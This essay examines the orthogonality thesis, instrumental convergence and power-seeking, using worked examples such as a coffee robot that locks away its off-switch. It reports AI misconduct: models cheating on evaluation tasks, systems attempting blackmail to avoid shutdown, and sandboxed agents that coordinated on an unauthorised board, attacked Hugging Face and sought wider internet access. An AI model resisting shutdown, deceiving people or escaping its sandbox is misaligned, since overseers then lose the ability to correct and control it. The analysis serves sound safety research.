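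METR used other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore have produced more honest attempts at the long tasks, and a narrower estimate, without any change in the model's skill.

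## Whether any level of capability can go with any final goal

A machine's skill and motivation need not limit each other, even though it is hard to measure the skill separately from the motivation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, then according to the thesis nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist.

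### The argument for the thesis

Bostrom's argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
2. An agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal.
3. An agent's skill at searching therefore doesn't determine its goal.

By the definition in the first step, a machine is no less intelligent for having a pointless or cruel goal. But a definition can't show that a brilliant machine with a pointless goal could exist, so the second step has to. The second step plainly holds for the junction robot, whose planner works with either list of utilities. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis would be trivially true of any AI whose designers wrote its utility function into a program in this way. But neural networks and people don't have a separate utility function, so he offers a more general argument.

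He starts with AIXI, Hutter's ideal but impossible agent, which would pursue any goal that we could measure and reward. Suppose an agent like AIXI had to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who rejects the thesis for a particular goal must therefore believe that this agent would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce the machine.

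This doesn't quite prove the thesis, because critics dispute whether the designer could succeed. Armstrong's most persuasive observation is that a critic would also have to deny that a well-resourced human society could pursue the goal effectively. Societies and companies can organise themselves around very strange goals if the incentives are strong enough, and a company's staff needn't care about its product. Armstrong claims only to have made it more plausible that we could build an AI with any goal, not to have proved it.

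### Exceptions

Bostrom wrote "more or less" because he recognised some exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also be connected to the machine's decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. If an engineer saves the words "cure all diseases" in a file that the planner never reads, the machine doesn't have that goal. An intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

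Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent might want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another might have a goal so complicated that it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal needn't be achievable. An agent could work on disproving a basic law of logic even though it could never succeed.

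These exceptions exclude few of the goals that people worry about, such as maximising paperclips. But Armstrong claims only that such agents can exist. He doesn't try to show that an agent's goal would stay the same while its intelligence increased.

### Hume's theory and Parfit's Tuesdays

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact there is, including facts about what is good, without wanting anything new. This would support the orthogonality thesis, but philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, and Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

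- The agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- A machine might have nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still be able to pursue any given goal.

Each of these possibilities needs its own support. For example, we can imagine a woman whose craving for a drug overrides everything she believes about its effects, but it doesn't follow that she would still have the craving after a treatment that made her far more intelligent. Bostrom shows that the thesis is compatible with several theories of motivation, but not that any of the three possibilities is real.

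Parfit describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. On a Monday, he would choose agony the next day over slight pain on Wednesday. Bostrom uses him to show that someone can have a strange preference and still plan extremely well, but whether the man plans well depends on the goal we attribute to him. He plans badly if he wants as little pain as possible over his whole life, but well if he wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays.

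Parfit adds that the man cares about his pain in the normal way during each Tuesday. So he might pay on Monday to move a painful operation to Tuesday, then pay again on Tuesday morning to postpone it. To carry out his Monday plan, he would have to make the appointment impossible to change. A machine that always wants to count grains of sand illustrates Bostrom's point better, because its strange preference doesn't reverse.

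Bostrom makes a similar argument about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, he says an agent could still be an excellent planner while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. Critics have replied that such an agent would be bad at predicting people, who often act for moral reasons. But knowing what people believe about right and wrong is probably enough to predict them. A historian who doesn't share a congregation's faith can still predict when its members will fast. The criticism works only if an agent can't understand moral beliefs well without coming to share them.

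### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of means-ends reasoning. They object to its role in a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

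They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. They think both premises are true on these readings, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is only instrumental, it is unclear why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any person, but their calculations cover only the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order,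 while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt that it can go with any goal. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, may let the child win, or stop playing to attend to something more important. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out that robbing a bank would help it win at Go couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both broad enough to make AI an existential risk and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection. They still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

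Their examples don't all support the distinction. The general who gives up a battle still has the final goal of winning the war. The adult who lets the child win may have wanted an enjoyable afternoon. In both cases, someone drops one instrumental goal because another serves the final goal better. An example of reflection that goes beyond means-ends reasoning would have to involve a change in the final goal.

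### Is reflection on goals more means-ends reasoning?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge that goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still have its original goal, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips. That would usually mean keeping its current goal.

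We can see this at the junction. Suppose the robot can choose its own goal before it picks a corridor.

| Goal the robot adopts | What it then does | Chance of red | Chance of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red room | Goes left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reach the blue room | Goes right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A robot that starts with the red goal compares 0.9 with 0.2 and keeps its goal. A robot that starts with the blue goal compares 0.8 with 0.1 and also keeps its goal. Both have reflected on their goals without making a mistake, and better information about the corridors wouldn't make them agree.

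Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from accepting it as true. A more intelligent machine should be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, even if it can consider the idea. Likewise, the Go player could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, without accepting it. If "utility" means the number of games it wins, the thought is false, because killing everyone without affecting that number has a utility of exactly zero. If "negative utility" means more suffering, the machine may agree with the thought and not care.

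The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that switched had never been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

This reply makes his position too easy to defend. Whatever goal a machine ends up with, we can say that its original goal included an instruction to switch, much as we earlier built a utility function out of a robot's behaviour. We can always describe reflection as means-ends reasoning in this way, but we can't use the description to predict whether a particular machine will change its goal. Häggström acknowledges that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

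Some reflection also fits the description poorly. Someone who wants to live well may spend years wondering what that involves. She is still working out what her goal is, rather than choosing a means to a goal she has already defined. Bostrom suggests that people often seem happy to let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Häggström says our flexibility may be a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence. His reply is strong for a machine with an explicit, complete utility function, which has nothing left to clarify. It is weaker for a machine without one, and a network that has learned from human text may have goals as vague and conflicting as ours.

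Häggström also says that for him to be wrong, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but doesn't rule it out, and Müller and Cannon don't show that they do. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If the true morality valued only pleasure, a superintelligent machine might replace us with matter that could feel more pleasure.

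Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. A path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas every path ends at the same point if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of end points, and a machine's original goal would determine which one it reached. Designers would then have some choice about the final goal, but couldn't pick just any goal.

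### Does means-ends reasoning require a desire?

Critics have also objected that Bostrom can't separate intelligence from desire if intelligence includes means-ends reasoning, because nobody can reason about means without an end. This is a fair point about the definition, but it doesn't refute the thesis that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. That thesis is compatible with the agent needing some goal. A driver needs a destination before she can plan a route, but her skill at planning routes doesn't determine where she wants to go.

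The breadth of a goal may matter more. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, call a desire "productive" if it can guide behaviour in many situations. A hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby will form a new desire to eat the salad. The chess program AlphaZero has the much narrower goal of arranging the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If its goal were to win chess matches in general, and it knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

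Jebari and Lundborg argue that an agent can get new desires only from those it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A narrow desire can't produce a broader one, so AlphaZero couldn't start acting in the wider world just by getting better at chess. If they are right, a machine's goal can limit what it achieves. A machine whose only goal concerns a digital chessboard would do badly on a test of many different tasks, however good its planner.

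This exception is serious if capability means what a machine does with its own goal, but less so if it means what the machine could do with a goal that someone else supplied, as in the definition under study. A narrow goal can still limit skill indirectly by giving the machine less reason to learn about anything else. But this excludes only narrow goals, and maximising paperclips is a very broad one, since almost any knowledge or resource might help.

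### Goals that change as machines become more capable

A machine may behave very differently as it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same. Jebari and Lundborg imagine an AI whose goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore. While it knows little, it looks like a specialised industrial tool. When it learns that there is ore under people's homes, it starts planning to remove the homes. Only its knowledge and skill have changed, though an observer might think its goal had changed too.

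Bostrom mentions several reasons some agents might have to change the goal itself. An agent might want to become one that is motivated by compassion. It might delete part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. Or it might change its goal because others can see the goal and will treat the agent differently depending on what it is.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the last of these reasons. In one of its examples, a machine promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Suppose her help adds 10 to the machine's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has helped, the machine gets 10 if it breaks its promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees that the machine would break its promise, so she doesn't help and the machine gets 0.

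The machine can do better by changing its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises. Breaking the promise is now worth 10 − 5 = 5, while keeping it is still worth 7. If Alice can see the change, she will expect to get her reward, so she will help. The machine then gets 7 instead of 0 by its original utility function. A smarter machine is more likely to notice this opportunity, so its goal depends partly on its intelligence.

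However, greater intelligence doesn't always lead to more honesty. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it doesn't know which it is facing, it will just raid the fields. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak, and it will lose 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing and always raids, so the machine loses only 10.

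A series of sensible changes to a machine's goal can also leave it with one that is terrible by its original standards. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To win each other's trust, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first machine now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was good by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was bad for paperclips, but then the thumbtack maximiser would have had less reason to trust it.

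How much a machine's goal changes depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues accept the full orthogonality thesis for a machine so powerful that it needn't care how others treat it. A machine with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. If many equally advanced machines competed for scarce resources and failed to cooperate, and even a small disadvantage was fatal, the survivors might give up nearly everything they originally wanted and all end up with almost the same utility function, one suited to survival.

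The paper therefore distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, that each combination is possible in some environment. The examples count only against the strong version. They are also theoretical, and they assume that machines can edit their own utility functions in ways that others can at least partly verify. A trained network may have no separate utility function to edit, and even its developers find it hard to tell what it is pursuing.

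### Possible goals and likely goals

Even if a highly capable machine could have almost any goal, the machines people build may have only a few kinds of goal. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal we chose, even if we knew how to make it intelligent. Armstrong expects particular teams to build the first such machines with particular methods and aims, so the machines' goals will probably fall within a narrow range. He says the main lesson of the thesis for designers is that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

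*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts that Bostrom gives good reasons to reject the idea that AI is bound to behave morally. But it objects that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they move from the thesis, which is a claim about what is possible, to a claim about what is likely. To estimate that chance, we need evidence about how developers train machines and what the training produces.

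Training can link capability to goals even if the link isn't necessary. Suppose a company trains its most capable models hardest to follow instructions. Its more capable models will then be more obedient, although someone who stole the best one might be able to retrain it to disobey. The methods that teach a model to complete long tasks may also make it more persistent in pursuing goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models expressed more consistent preferences, which may be such a link. These findings can help us predict what the next model will be like if its developers train it similarly. They don't refute the orthogonality thesis, because it also covers machines that nobody has built.

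## Whether talk of goals brings human motives back in

The orthogonality thesis and the definition of capability both refer to goals. We learn the word "goal" as it applies to people, who usually have feelings about their goals. Someone who hears that a machine has the goal of making paperclips may imagine that it longs for paperclips, even after reading Bostrom's warning against treating machines as people. Whether the word misleads depends on which of several things the reader takes it to imply.

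### Three meanings of "goal"

A goal can be a ranking of outcomes that fits a machine's behaviour, a state inside the machine that guides its behaviour, or a felt desire. If a robot keeps turning left at a junction and we say that its goal is the red room, we could mean any of these.

| What we might mean | What would make it true | How we could check |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking that fits | The robot chooses as it would if it ranked red first | Compare the predictions with its choices |
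| A guiding state | Something inside the robot steers it towards the red room | Change that state and see whether the robot goes elsewhere |
| A felt want | The robot experiences wanting to be there | No agreed test exists |

An evaluator needs a ranking of outcomes to score a machine's capability, but she can supply the ranking herself. The ranking doesn't have to match the machine's choices, so strictly speaking the definition applies even to a machine that has no goal of its own.

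We need to refer to a state that guides the machine's choices when we ask whether an engineer could replace its goal, or what it will do in circumstances unlike any we have seen. A ranking that fits its past choices may not fit the ones it makes in those new circumstances. The definition does not require the machine to feel a want.

Mistakes arise when someone establishes one of these and then relies on another. Every machine maximises some utility function, if this means only that some ranking fits its behaviour. It doesn't follow that the machine will resist an engineer who tries to change the function, because that would require a guiding state, and there is even less reason to conclude that the machine will resent her.

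### Predicting a machine by its beliefs and goals

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. In the physical stance, an observer follows the currents through its circuits. In the design stance, the observer works out what each part of the program should do next. In the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the computer knows the position and wants to win, looks for the best move, and predicts that the computer will play it. The intentional stance is much quicker, and it may be the only practical way to predict a strong program's moves.

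More generally, the observer decides what a system ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. If her predictions keep succeeding, she has found a ranking that fits the behaviour and has reason to keep using this method. She can leave open what happens inside the system and whether it feels anything. The predictive measures of agency and goal-directedness described earlier quantify how well such predictions succeed.

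John McCarthy made a similar case in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He distinguished capability from motivation in everyday words by asking when we might properly say that a booking program knows a customer wants to fly to Boston and can make the reservation, but won't.

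His simplest example was a thermostat. He ascribed to it three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He ascribed nothing else to it, not even an opinion about whether the heating was on. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

Searle read human associations into McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In a 1983 passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he called McCarthy's view his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers. He had asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy had listed the three beliefs. The answer sounds absurd because a person who believes that a room is too cold also knows what cold feels like and could tell us about other rooms. McCarthy had explicitly left this out of his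 claim, writing that we needn't even say the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the words belong to our language and not to the thermostat's.

McCarthy has a better argument for his view, which comes from a fault in his own heating. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Talking about beliefs and attempts let McCarthy distinguish wrong information from a lack of ability without tracing every wire.

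McCarthy thought we would need such talk even if we knew exactly how a machine worked. He imagined robots in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. The robots could know the rule and the starting position of their whole world, but any simulation they ran would be slower than the world, so they could never use it to predict what their neighbours were about to do. He claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to the others.

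McCarthy didn't extend this argument to human motives. He wrote that machines could behave intelligently without love or hate, and that human motivation seems to have many accidental features that a Martian might not share. He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time rather than as a complete mind, and in his abstract he recommends doing this "conservatively". Someone who follows his method and ascribes a goal to a machine has no reason yet to ascribe fear or pride to it.

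McCarthy preferred the ascription that needed the fewest beliefs and made the machine's behaviour look fairly rational. He doubted that two very different ascriptions would ever do this equally well for a machine of practical interest, just as a cryptogram almost never has two solutions unless it is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs give us reason to be less confident. Preferring rational behaviour rules out their minimiser, but only because the observer has assumed in advance that the machine isn't a minimiser.

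McCarthy also saw a difficulty in the phrase "it can, but it won't". He proposed that a machine's action is deliberate if different intentions would have led to a different action. To apply this test, we have to imagine changing the machine's intentions while leaving its knowledge and skill alone. McCarthy noted that the world usually doesn't divide into parts we can vary separately like this, although an approximate theory of it may. So "it can, but it won't" might be true within a useful theory of a neural network, even if an engineer could find no part of the network that held only the goal.

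### McDermott and G0034

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reports his view that a researcher who called his main loop UNDERSTAND was begging the question until he proved otherwise, and might mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that such names describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

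We can try this on the junction robot. If we rename its list of utilities G0034, we can still show that swapping two of the numbers sends the robot to the other room, so the list deserves the name "goal", at least in the sense of a guiding state. But suppose a researcher studies a trained network, finds a pattern of activity that grows stronger as the robot approaches the red room, and labels it GOAL. If she renamed it G0034, she could say only that it grows stronger near the red room. It might steer the robot there, or it might just register the colour red. Until she alters the pattern and watches what the robot does, the label adds nothing to her explanation.

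McDermott's advice is compatible with most of what McCarthy wrote, since McCarthy wanted each ascription to help someone predict or repair a machine. The advice conflicts with one of McCarthy's six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals, which was that the result is likely to resemble the structure the designer had in mind. This makes debugging easier as long as the program roughly follows the design. But a designer who has named a faulty routine GOAL may be less likely than others to notice that the program is pursuing something else.

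### The coffee robot

A machine's behaviour can suggest a human motive even if nobody has given its parts suggestive names. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if it delivers a hot cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it succeeds. If it does nothing about the switch, its expected utility is 0.90. It can also stop to lock the cupboard that contains the switch. This rules out a shutdown, but the coffee may go cold.

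If the delay lowers the chance of success by 0.02, locking the cupboard gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and the robot locks it. If the delay lowers the chance by 0.15, locking gives only 0.85, and the robot leaves the cupboard open. The robot locks the cupboard whenever the delay lowers that chance by less than 0.10, the chance of a shutdown. Its utility function contains no term for survival, and nothing in the calculation represents fear.

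Suppose a second robot does value survival, and gets 1 for delivering the coffee and another 1 for still being on at the end. If locking the cupboard lowers its utility by 0.15, its expected utility is 0.85 + 1 = 1.85 if it locks the cupboard and 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 if it leaves it open.

| Situation | Robot that values only the coffee | Robot that also values staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Locking costs 0.02 | Locks the cupboard | Locks the cupboard |
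| Locking costs 0.15 | Leaves it open | Locks the cupboard |
| Locking costs 0.02, but another robot would finish the delivery | Leaves it open | Locks the cupboard |
| It has already delivered the coffee | Has no reason to lock | Locks the cupboard |

An observer who saw only the situation in the top row might say that both robots wanted to live, but she would be wrong about one of them in all the other rows. The two explanations lead to different predictions, so she could test them without settling whether either robot feels anything.

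The coffee robot's behaviour also depends on several assumptions. It must know about the switch, be able to lock the cupboard, plan far enough ahead to see that locking it would prevent a shutdown, and treat a shutdown only as an obstacle. Suppose people switch the robot off only when delivering the coffee would do harm, perhaps because the cup has cracked, and the robot assigns −1 to a harmful delivery. Even with no penalty for locking the cupboard, the expected utility of locking it would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80, compared with 0.90 for leaving it open, so the robot would let people switch it off. This is the idea behind Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about our objectives.

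### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Stephen Omohundro generalised from cases like this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives".

Bostrom accepted the idea but thought the word "drive" too suggestive of human urges. The coffee robot gives a practical reason to agree with him. People stay hungry when food is expensive, but the robot has no reason to lock the cupboard once the penalty for doing so exceeds 0.10. Someone who thought the robot had a survival drive would wrongly expect it to keep trying to lock the cupboard.

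Bostrom's alternative was the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying in operation is one example. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it keeps running. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that such instrumental goals are useful. Machines with quite different final goals may therefore behave more alike as they become more capable, and it may be harder to infer a machine's final goal from what it does.

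Bostrom also mentions that a digital copy of a human brain could inherit the motives of the person it came from. A language model isn't such a copy, but developers train it on a great deal of text by people who are afraid of dying. If it resists a shutdown, it may be reasoning about its task or continuing a familiar kind of story. Either explanation could fit the experiments Arbel and colleagues cite, in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. An experimenter could learn more by repeating the test after the system had finished its task, or after telling it that another system would take over.

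*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues that Omohundro misunderstood what a program's goals are. The post accepts that it is useful to say a chess program has goals, but says those goals have meaning only within the possibilities its designers told it to search. A chess program can't decide to steal computing power, however fast it becomes, because it searches only chess moves. A military drone that could already identify and kill people might kill an opponent if someone taught it chess, but its designers would have given it that option.

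This is right about chess programs, and it is why the coffee robot has to know about its switch. It is much less reassuring about systems that can write and run their own code, because designers can't list in advance everything such systems might try. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, said in an interview that the agents had also tried to get better internet access because it might be useful to them in general. That fits Bostrom's thesis well, though it is one incident, and it began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete legitimately.

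### How many goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with a theorem. They define an agent's power in a situation as roughly the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They then ask whether an optimal policy usually leads to situations with more power.

For example, suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and then choose one of three rooms. If it values each of the four possible endings differently, it can rank them in 24 ways. A room comes first in 18 of these rankings, and being off comes first in 6. Staying on is the best choice for three quarters of the rankings because it leaves three endings available instead of one.

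The theorem covers a much larger class of environments. Shuffling the rewards of any reward function among the situations in every possible way produces a set of functions. If the environment has the right kind of symmetry, at least as many functions in this set favour keeping more options open as favour having fewer. The proof does not refer to fear, ambition or any other motive.

It does assume that the environment has a limited number of possible situations, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that the agent follows a perfectly optimal policy. It also assumes that goals attach rewards to situations, and it counts every way of shuffling those rewards among the situations equally. The outcome also depends on how finely we divide the situations. If we distinguish five ways of being off, such as off in the cupboard and off on the charging stand, there are eight endings, and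 an "off" ending now comes first in most of the rankings, five eighths of them.

Developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them, and they don't produce perfectly optimal policies. Turner also argues, in a later essay on reward, that a trained network may not pursue the reward that shaped it. We can use the theorem to identify which choices serve most goals in a given environment, but to predict what a real machine will do, we also need to know what its training produced.

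In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) examines what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance, and making choices that give it more choices later.

A simple example reproduces the bias against chance. Four rooms each have a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two corridors each lead to one room for certain, and a third leads to one of the other two rooms with equal probability. The third corridor's value is the average of two rooms, so it is less often very high. That corridor is best only about 29% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three corridors had the same chance.

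Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that his results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. Even a real bias can matter little. If one of an agent's thousand options is twice as likely as each of the others to be best, the agent will still hardly ever choose it.

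This criticism is strong against predictions of what machines will do that assume nothing about their goals. It is weaker when we know the goal and the circumstances. The coffee robot should lock the cupboard when locking carries a utility penalty of 0.02, and what an agent with random desires would do doesn't affect that calculation. Gallow's bias towards having more choices may also favour staying on in many environments, since a machine that is off usually can't choose anything. But we have to check this in each case, and we can do so directly for a machine with a particular goal.

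### Whose survival?

The term "self-preservation" brings in another human assumption, that an agent has one body and one life. Bostrom points out that a software agent might move between bodies or make exact copies of itself, so it might have little reason to preserve any particular body or copy. It would usually have more reason to preserve its final goal, because a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. He thinks people seem to put survival ahead of preserving their goals because survival is normally one of their final goals.

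Arbel and colleagues show why this matters in practice. If all the running copies of a language model share the same goals, ending one conversation doesn't threaten those goals, because the other copies can keep pursuing them. If each conversation has its own goal, ending it is more like switching off the coffee robot. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its models, the numbers that training adjusts, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that this won't have the intended effect if the goals belong to individual conversations rather than to the weights.

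They make a similar point with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter them either, and Anna may even confess to things Betty did. In that case, the law would have to treat the twins as a single agent.

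The Hugging Face attack contained a hint of this. Some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others. An observer who assumed each agent had a human-like wish to survive wouldn't have expected that. She might have predicted it better by treating the group as the agent, though the group's behaviour doesn't prove that all its members had the same goal.

### Labels for outputs

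Some recent writers try to avoid the problem by applying terms like "shutdown avoidance" only to what a system produces. In a January 2026 study, Hoscilowicz uses them as labels for groups of outputs under a scoring rule. If a model writes a plan to evade its monitors, the plan counts as "convergence", but he doesn't infer that the model intends anything.

His experiment, described earlier, added one of two opposing instructions to each scenario. He tested Qwen3 models with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The base versions were trained only to predict text, the instruct versions were also trained to follow instructions, and the thinking versions were trained to reason at length. The table shows the share of usable answers that the judge, another language model, classified as "convergence".

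| Model | Told to protect its ability to act | Told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| Smaller, instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| Smaller, thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| Larger, base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| Larger, instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| Larger, thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

If we had described these models as having a survival drive, we might not have expected a short instruction to make such a difference. The base models changed least, probably because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. Hoscilowicz also notes that, when instructed to accept overrides, the larger instruct and thinking models gave fewer "convergence" answers than the smaller ones. For the instruct models, however, the difference is about one answer, and he warns against reading much into gaps of a few percentage points.

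The high figures are also hard to interpret. A model told to protect its ability to act may just be following instructions when it does so. The study didn't include a version of each scenario without an added instruction, so we don't know what the models would have written on their own.

The labels also don't remove mental terms altogether. To decide whether an answer proposes deception or an attempt to evade monitoring, the judge has to distinguish a plan to mislead someone from an honest mistake, and this depends on what the plan is for. Hoscilowicz can decline to say what the model intends, but his scoring rule still relies on ideas about what people intend when they write such things. This does little harm as long as readers know that the percentages describe texts, and that a written plan to copy a model to another computer isn't evidence that the model would carry it out.

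### "Want" in a behaviourist sense

Arbel and colleagues use the language of human motives much more freely. They propose that the law allow a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that can hold property and lose it. If a system harms someone, a court could take some of the company's assets, and a system that needs those assets for its goals would have a reason to behave better. They expect the objection that fines work on people because people feel fear and frustration, and reply that they use words like "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense", to describe systems that act in complex ways which tend to bring about particular results.

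The reply works for their basic argument. They point out that bacteria change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change, and that dodder, a parasitic plant, grows towards tomato plants rather than wheat. Neither needs to feel disappointed to respond to its surroundings. Similarly, the coffee robot would leave the cupboard open if we fined it the price of the coffee whenever it locked the cupboard and it needed that money to buy the coffee.

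A purely behaviourist "want" still can't support everything they predict. They expect AI systems to respond to legal penalties that the systems never encountered in training. Past behaviour is some evidence for this, but the prediction also assumes that whatever produced that behaviour will work the same way under new conditions. They compare training to teaching a puppy not to urinate in the living room, which then urinates in the bedroom. We could describe the puppy's behaviour in the living room perfectly and still be wrong about the bedroom. To do better, we would need to know something about the state that guides the puppy, which the behaviourist wording deliberately leaves out.

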